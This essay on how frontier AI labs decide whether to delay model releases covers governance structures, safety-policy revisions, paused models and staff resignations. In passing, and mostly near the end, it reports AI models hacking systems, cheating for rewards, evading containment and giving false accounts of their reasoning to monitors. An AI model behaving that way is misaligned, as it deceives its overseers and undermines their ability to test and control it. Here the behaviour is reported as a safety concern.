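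In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis used Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter to explain the purpose of public benefit corporation status. Musk offered far more than advisers thought Twitter was worth, so the directors had a duty to shareholders to accept, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse, but they also have wide leeway to decide what counts as a benefit to the public. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against that benefit, so the people an unsafe release would endanger have no claim. The status therefore protects directors who want to give up profit for safety, but gives them very little incentive to do so.

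Anthropic's answer to that problem is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove four of its seven directors. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and existing trustees choose new ones. Another law professor, Kevin Frazier, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

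The trustees can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board, but in early October 2026 they had filled only three of their four seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The other three directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and an investors' representative. Amodei breaks ties as chief executive, so those three would have won if they had voted together.

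When Anthropic listed, it gave its seven founders a majority of the ordinary votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy.

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
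| F | The founders' company | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost none |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

If the trustees wanted to stop a release that Amodei favoured, they could replace their four directors with people who would vote to stop it and who could dismiss him if he refused. Neither public shareholders nor the founders alone could prevent this. But according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic's employees could therefore help to defeat the Trust with a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's employees defeated their board by threatening to leave.

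Whether that makes people safer depends on the employees. Many of them want the company to hold back its strongest models, so they might well side with cautious trustees. But they also own shares, and they might trust Amodei more than trustees they barely know, as most of OpenAI's staff trusted Altman.

Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The membership of the board's safety and risk committee gives his view some support. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members in October 2026 were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, who may know a great deal about regulating dangerous products. OpenAI's foundation, with Kolter and Christiano, has more technical expertise in AI on its board, but Anthropic's trustees have the advantage of owning nothing that would lose value from a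 delay.

Neither arrangement settles who makes an ordinary release decision at Anthropic. Frazier said he hadn't seen an explicit requirement for management to refer a dangerous model to the board. If there isn't one, the trustees may learn of a disputed release only after it has happened.

### What going public changes

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company raised about $117 billion after costs, at $83 a share. Shareholders who dislike a company's strategy can usually vote out its directors or sell their shares to a buyer who will. At Anthropic they can do neither without the support of the Trust or the founders, so Amodei wouldn't lose his job over a delay that lowered profits unless people who had joined the company for its mission turned against him.

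Anthropic has also warned investors in its S-1 filing, which lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the dangers of its technology, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Such a warning makes it harder for shareholders to sue later on the grounds that the company hid its priorities.

Mowshowitz was still disappointed, because he thinks the filing mentions existential risk too briefly and plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He writes that, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Anthropic presents pacing as something the whole industry must do together. He adds that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. Lawyers write such documents to sell shares and avoid lawsuits, so the tone is weak evidence of what Amodei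 would do in a crisis. The statement about recursive self-improvement is more worrying, because it gives investors a reason to expect research that a cautious company might have to slow down.

The strongest commercial pressure now comes from contracts rather than votes. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, about ten years of revenue at its late November 2026 rate. The $131 billion it already had and the $117 billion it raised would cover less than a third of that. Unless the contracts are flexible, the company has to keep growing quickly to pay for them, and a six-month delay would reduce its income without reducing what it owes.

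Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also owners. Google put about $10 billion into the share sale. Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of stock, supplies computing equipment and has offered to lend Anthropic money to help pay for it. These companies may have little voting power, but Anthropic needs their chips and credit. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience as it burns billions of dollars. It would have to ask for even more patience if it also held back its best product.

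OpenAI hasn't listed yet, but Not For Private Gain cites reports that it plans to in 2027 or sooner. The foundation's powers should survive a listing, since the company generally can't create new shares with a vote on directors unless the foundation agrees. Those powers might make the shares harder to sell, however, and a critic told Fortune (2026) that if investors balk at the structure, OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. A Harvard law paper comparing OpenAI and Anthropic favors Anthropic's structure.

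### A laboratory inside an ordinary company

Google DeepMind has none of these arrangements. It belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which is an ordinary corporation with no public purpose in law. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence before Google ended the talks in 2021. The prospectus for Google's 2004 initial public offering included the motto "Don't Be Evil", but as Ortutay notes, it wasn't legally binding.

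Alphabet's directors could delay a dangerous model. Courts give directors wide discretion over business decisions, and a catastrophe would hurt shareholders too. But a board that counts only shareholders' losses will accept far too much risk, because nearly all of the expected loss falls on other people.

Alphabet could delay a model more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI. It made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, so it could hold back a model for six months and still pay its suppliers. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also have about half of the shareholder votes and could protect a cautious management from other investors. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling their latest models but, unlike Alphabet, have given a trust or foundation outside management the legal power to insist on caution.

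## Written safety policies and the releases they have held back

Managers at Anthropic and OpenAI make most release decisions themselves, using written safety policies that are meant to define in advance how serious a danger must be to stop work. Such a policy needs to specify a capability that would make a model dangerous, a test for it, the safeguards that a model with that capability must have, and what happens if those safeguards are missing.

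In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold is a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic tests its models for this ability, and any model that might have it needs filters that block dangerous requests, a programme that rewards outsiders for finding ways around the filters, and protection against theft of its weights. What the company must do if the filters don't work can cost it the most money. If it must hold back the model until they work, the policy is a risk ceiling, but if it only has to report that they don't, it can still weigh the danger against the benefits of a release.

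### From a promise to pause to a promise to explain

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its safety policy in September of that year. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, borrowing the idea from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models or delay their release whenever its safeguards fell behind. It defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the limit was much stricter than one meant only to prevent extinction. It also wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models didn't make it "acceptable" for its own models to pose one.

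That refusal soon weakened. Williams and Freund, two researchers at the think tank GovAI, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also let the company rely on temporary measures while it finished the required safeguards, provided these kept the risk acceptable.

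On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. It removed an earlier commitment, which Williams and Freund quote, "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits to the world justify the risks. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that rivals pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too.

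| Version | If safeguards aren't ready | If a rival goes ahead without them |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Keep to the policy, except in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Pause training or delay release | May lower safeguards, while urging the US government to act |
| February 2026 | Report the risk and explain whether the benefits justify it | Must delay only in certain cases, such as having a clear lead |

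Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models appeared before such trials could finish. Governments had done little, and one company alone might be unable to provide some of the stronger safeguards. A RAND report described the highest standard of protection for model weights, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

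These are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic could have met its own standards, but the last one is a strange reason to drop the pause. When Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it expected that later safeguards might depend on "unsolved research problems", and the pause was its answer to that situation. Anthropic has since changed its view of pausing alone, and now thinks that if it did, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

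Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. Williams and Freund write that many people had thought the pause was binding and that Anthropic hadn't corrected them. They fear that the company is now more likely to release an unacceptably risky model, and that others will weaken their own policies. A pause would have been convincing evidence of danger, because a company gives up so much by pausing. A report in which the company admits a high risk but defends the release won't get the same attention.

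Even so, they prefer an honest policy to a promise they never expected Anthropic to keep. They also mention a flaw that critics of the change tend to overlook. The old version gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company to pause.

### If a rival releases first

Anthropic's present rules depend on its competitors' progress and safeguards. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This requirement applies only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." If all the competitors at that level have strong safeguards, Anthropic must match them, and delay if necessary. Neither rule covers a close race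 against a careless rival. For other circumstances, Anthropic writes only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Under the April 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind set a looser condition in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and said that its own use of them may depend on whether other companies adopt them.

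OpenAI's conditions are the strictest of these because they limit how far it can lower its standard in response to a careless rival. But a company only slightly safer than a reckless one may still be very dangerous.

Comparisons with rivals can also make a large risk look small. Suppose ten companies each release a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. The total risk is about 1 in 1,000, and each company can truthfully say that nine tenths of it would exist without its own model. But if each life is valued at $1 million, each model carries an expected loss of $800 billion to people alive today. A company weighing that loss against a $10 billion profit should hold the model back, however small its share of the total risk.

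### Mythos, Astra and a delayed training run

Anthropic's best-known delay had little to do with the thresholds in its policy. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company didn't open Mythos-class models to general use until June 2026. Amodei warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such models could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. Yet the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic had removed its references to them in February, according to Williams and Freund, and before that had only listed them as a capability to watch. The company's leaders therefore held Mythos back on their own judgement. The lost revenue is hard to estimate because Anthropic kept selling its other models.

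OpenAI's pause over Astra followed a written threshold more closely. The company announced the model on 2 August 2026, together with ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Five days later it said that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" (Li, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*). "Critical" is the level in the Preparedness Framework for a model that could, without human help, attack well-defended critical systems or plan and carry out an entire cyberattack.

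OpenAI continued some work on the model, and Li reported that it was still assessing Astra's abilities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed a wider release. 智东西's *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's statement of 18 August, gives the fullest account of what it paused. Part of the pause affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

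| Activity | What OpenAI did | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | Paused it by 7 August | Many training and evaluation jobs were still on hold on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | Paused it | Two weeks |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning on a frontier model | Put it on hold | Still on hold on 18 August |

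OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two separate causes, the early evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra took no part. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. Altman said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

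OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra had reached the critical level. A safety limit has to work this way when tests are ambiguous. The company later held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as well. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI chose not to release it because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

Anthropic, by contrast, had published a 186-page report that August, four days before OpenAI's statement, and said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described in the report. By November it had decided on the six-week delay to its next model's pretraining. According to Lotz, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary.

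Such a six-week delay might cost Anthropic roughly $1.9 billion in sales. At its annualized revenue of $81 billion in late November, the company takes in about $9.3 billion in six weeks, and this estimate assumes the new model would have raised that by a fifth. By the earlier valuation of lives, the delay is worth that cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 4 million.

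Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to Parekh, so investors didn't seem to mind it. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how the company would behave if safety required something its shareholders strongly opposed.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed nine of Anthropic's actions that he thought were hard to reconcile with its image. Amodei answered him publicly and at length, and Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange. The table groups some of Calvin's items and compares them with other evidence.

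| Calvin's criticism | Amodei's answer | What other evidence adds |
|---|---|---|
| A team to design its own chips, $500 billion in computing deals, and huge spending on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business that began before he called for pacing | Mowshowitz later counted about $800 billion in computing commitments |
| Claude leads 26% of AI development tasks | The same | The figure is Anthropic's own estimate, for August 2026 |
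| The 2026 policy abandons the promise to slow or stop alone | The company needs flexibility | The wording of the policy bears this out, though earlier versions had exceptions |
| A weaker "compliance framework" alongside the policy | The company needs flexibility | Anthropic says it uses this document to meet legal requirements |
| A letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration | Anthropic could have handled it better | Anthropic had given the models internet access by accident, but this doesn't explain why they broke into systems |
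| The remark "you can't do safety from second place" | Anthropic could have handled it better | Amodei wrote in November that setting an example also works from second place, though less well |
| A draft federal bill that would override many state laws | Anthropic could have handled it better | Amodei wrote in November that states should be free to go further in most areas |

Most of Calvin's facts are accurate, and Amodei moved closer to his critics' position on the last two items in his November essay. Calling the spending ordinary business is a weaker answer, because it is ordinary for a company that wants to build stronger models quickly, which is what Calvin was complaining about.

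Amodei replied with his own list of choices from the past year that he called commercially costly and good for safety. They included withholding Mythos, strict filters against biological weapons, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and the dispute with the Defense Department. He thinks they far outweigh Calvin's list.

Some of these clearly cost money. Refusing Chinese customers gives up sales, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, as Axios reported. Amodei also cited a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a fund for public benefit. If Anthropic is worth $1 trillion, the gift is worth $50 billion, far more than the six-week delay is likely to cost.

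Other choices Anthropic has made are less convincing as sacrifices. It wrote in February that it had introduced its third level of safeguards, which includes the biological filters, "at reasonable costs". The export controls on chips that it supports hold back its Chinese competitors. Amodei's support for laws such as California's SB 53, which requires companies to publish their safety frameworks, was politically risky, but those laws also bind rivals. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices were costly overall, though he thinks other considerations had left the company little choice in several cases.

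Amodei's list shows that Anthropic will give up customers, money and political favour. But several of Calvin's items concern how fast the company builds stronger models, and nothing on Amodei's list directly slowed that down. The pretraining delay did, although Amodei announced it a month after his list.

### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The company can reach it in either of two ways. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI might double the pace of progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a company normally triples its computing power and triples the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, for a combined gain of

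3 × 3 = 9 times.

At double the pace, it would gain a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a year. To count, the pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

This is a higher bar than the first one in Anthropic's old policy. Under that policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic dropped both the threshold and the requirement in February.

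By August Anthropic was close to the threshold. Its risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated that the report's own figures implied 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

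On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem to meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier one covers only a single model, while the statement to investors is about where the research is heading.

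Acting on a forecast is sensible because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research has happened, and Anthropic admitted to investors that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models, and the filing omits the models' names and how much acceleration the company expects.

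The policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop at this threshold. The company has to:

- pursue ambitious research on security
- keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including bad behaviour by staff or by AI systems
- assess its models' alignment systematically
- become better at finding ways around its own filters than the outsiders it pays to look for them
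- publish risk reports on all this, with outside review.

Anthropic had already finished one of these tasks. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company reached its goal for testing its filters, almost three months early. In its 10 November filing, the company said it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish further reports. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current.

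The stricter rule for a company with a clear lead may not apply yet either. It concerns a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic doesn't think it has released one. Anthropic also doesn't have a clear lead over OpenAI.

The announcement gives some support to the argument about incentives. Days before selling shares to the public, Anthropic declared that it had met its most important threshold. It might have been much less willing to do so if the declaration had forced it to pause. The new policy may therefore produce more honest warnings, though partly because they have so few consequences.

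### Outside evaluators and speed limits

People outside a company can't tell whether it is following its safety policy unless someone independent has access to its internal work. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts with the kind of access employees have. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and a White House accord on superintelligence encourages other companies to take similar steps.

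For its study of Anthropic's research, METR examined internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. Chan and Huamani reported that METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published study, but METR could disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. This arrangement makes it harder for a company to mislead the public, but it doesn't give evaluators the power to block a release.

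Amodei wants the law to go further. In June he proposed that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could then block a model that failed, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the essay, strongly agrees with Amodei that obeying such a law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

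The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days. Häggström finds this so inadequate that he has revised his driving metaphor and now compares Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from a dangerous one. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra time Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because other research continues during each wait.

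A fixed wait also ends whether or not anyone has made the model safer. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, wrote on X that pacing should mean giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. By that measure, OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is a better basis for a rule than Anthropic's 14-day wait, because it depended on the condition of the model.

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay, Altman and Brockman proposed their evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4.

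Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This is a serious objection, since reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI chose to pause this kind of training in August. A limit would need to include tests of what models can do, but those tests have the same ambiguities that led Anthropic to abandon its own ceiling.

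### Ceilings that a company can move

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a ceiling on risk, though it had an exception and defined its limits by capabilities instead of probabilities. The current version keeps a ceiling for when Anthropic is clearly ahead, and firm minimum safeguards against biological weapons. Otherwise, the company decides whether the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic's safety policy requires it to consider benefits to the world, which is a much better test than profit. But when the company defends a decision by pointing to rivals, those benefits can include its own ability to do safety research and influence policy. Both depend partly on commercial success, so revenue can still count in favour of a release. The safety policy also doesn't require the company to state a probability or put a value on the loss, so outsiders may see the conclusion without being able to check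 the calculation.

OpenAI's framework came closer to working as a limit in August, because doubts about one threshold were enough to stop expensive work. But OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. There are good reasons to update a document that old, but a limit gives little protection if the company that reaches it can change it. Both companies have revised their rules as their models approached the levels the rules were written for.

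Both have also been more cautious at times than their policies required. Anthropic withheld Mythos and delayed its next training run, though no threshold obliged it to do either. That is fairly good evidence that its present leaders will accept some losses for safety, but rivals can't rely on that willingness when they decide whether to slow down, and a later chief executive could decide differently. Amodei wants governments to have the power to block releases, which would be a binding limit because the company couldn't remove it when it became expensive.

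## What dissenting staff and executives disagree about

Employees were arguing about these decisions before Anthropic existed, and some have resigned over them. Most of those involved who have worked on frontier models accept that AI could cause a catastrophe. They disagree about what extra time would achieve (f), what rivals would do (r), and whether their leaders will keep safety promises that become expensive. Trust in leaders matters, although it isn't one of the five premises, because staff who think a delay is justified still need their leaders to order it.

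### The split that created Anthropic

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until December 2020. He and several colleagues, including Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI announced at the time that the group's planned project would probably focus less on products and more on research. According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), Anthropic has presented itself as the more safety-minded company ever since.

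Amodei has denied the common assumption that the group objected to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. He says the founders believed that models would keep improving with more computing power and would therefore need much more safety work. He also says it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you could pursue your own with people you trust.

Both sides thought the danger was real, and both wanted their own company to keep developing AI. OpenAI's Charter already warned about a race without time for safety. Anthropic's founders wanted to build the same technology under different leaders, so the two sides disagreed about whom to trust with it.

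Their departure also added a competitor. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, adding a third team to a two-team race raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% if the teams are bitter rivals and know nothing about anyone's capability. The model treats all teams as equally careful, whereas Anthropic's founders expected to be more careful than OpenAI. But the plan to focus less on products didn't last, and by November 2026 Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI.

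### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Days later, Fortune cited about half a dozen people in reporting that the team had never come close to receiving its 20% share of computing power and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

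The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was based on the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 1.25% after four. Staff disagreed about whether the team should get the full amount every year or a quarter of it.

Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and Greg Brockman then argued that nobody has a proven playbook for reaching AGI, and that experience with real systems would help to develop one. They disagreed with Leike mainly about how much research to do before the dangerous systems existed. He wanted much more, while they expected to learn a lot by building and releasing models. Amodei's later view that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little gives them some support. But Leike was asking for computing power, not a pause,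 and OpenAI couldn't find out what his research would achieve without giving him enough computing power to do it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left a month earlier, had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely, but he then founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. He wanted to protect the research from short-term commercial pressure. Leike joined Anthropic.

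### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic. He had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and written one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. When he resigned in February 2026, he warned colleagues in a letter that the world was "in peril". The American Bazaar quotes him as writing that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to "set aside what matters most".

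Sharma said he had seen the same failing in himself and in society, and he was worried about several connected crises, of which AI was only one. His letter therefore does not seem to be a protest against Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, which it did later that month. Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, found the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". The letter is evidence that a senior safety researcher felt pressure to compromise, but not that the pressure ever changed a release.

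Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned the same week because the company had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She was concerned about harm to present users, not superintelligence. She wrote in The New York Times that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertising based on these disclosures could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent.

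Hitzig accepted that AI is expensive to run and that advertising can help pay for it. OpenAI says that advertisements support free access, are clearly labeled and don't affect ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules, but feared that the revenue would give the company a growing reason to break them. Her argument doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, and a company that put catastrophic risk above everything else could still treat its users badly.

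### What the July 2026 signatories agreed on

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later rose to about 1,400. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that research.

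Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted governments and companies to have the option later. Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki all signed, and their two companies officially endorsed the statement, so it was hardly a rebellion by staff against their employers.

The signatories agreed most clearly that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Their personal comments varied more. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race "deadly" and wanted companies to coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that safety measures might not keep up with new models arriving every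 couple of weeks.

Signing committed people to little. Those who wanted to slow down immediately could sign alongside those who only wanted a way to stop in an emergency, and neither group had to accept a delay to its own company's next model.

### Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention. His post passed 150 million views within days, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Senior people at both companies publicly agreed with him, though the argument wasn't new.

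Coxon thought that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is a complaint about how they judge p and L. He thought people at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. His disagreement with them is about r, and Tan's "saviour premium" comes from the belief he attributed to them.

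In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for only four months, said he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. But he predicted that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

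If he is right, the case for a careful company to keep competing is much weaker, because that case depends on the company remaining clearly safer than its rivals.

Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so his warning is hard to dismiss as marketing for the company. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but frightening the public would be an unlikely way to raise their value.

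Coxon's critics had a better point about evidence. Fortune (2026) quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who complained that he gave no specific examples of negligence that anyone could correct. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon wasn't really blowing the whistle, because he revealed nothing new about either company's practices. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), accepted that Coxon could testify to what many people at the two companies believe, but thought some of his other claims were speculative or outside his expertise.

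Two Anthropic researchers who supported Coxon kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He considers today's models low risk, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing AI systems, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

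Safety researchers who stay at AI companies often argue that they can do more good from the inside. Some would leave if they expected enough people at rival companies to do the same. Their position is close to that of a country in Roussel and colleagues' model, which may be willing to pause only if its rival pauses too. Critics reply that alignment researchers make the race look respectable, because the public assumes the experts have the danger under control.

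Whether a dissenting employee should stay or leave may depend on their job. The company loses safety work when an alignment researcher like Hubinger leaves, but a pretraining researcher like Coxon was making its models more capable. Coxon could therefore be right to leave and Hubinger right to stay, even if they agree about everything else.

According to Nolan, executives at both companies have claimed that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more capable models usually follow users' intentions better, even if their failures can be worse. They also hope that stronger models will help make later ones safe. If so, waiting without a stronger model would improve safety less. Pachocki shares that hope but still wants the industry to slow down. On 28 August, ten days after describing its pauses, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

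### Models that staff think are unsafe to release

By November, the argument had moved from future systems to models the companies had already built. The staff fears that Mills reported had a technical basis. Some of the strongest unreleased models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. During reinforcement learning, a more capable model can find more ways to cheat for rewards. Researchers used to catch dangerous plans by reading models' written reasoning, but the newest models write out less of it, and some have given a false account of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them.

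One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If so, waiting for test results would be much less useful, because a flawed model could pass the same tests as a harmless one.

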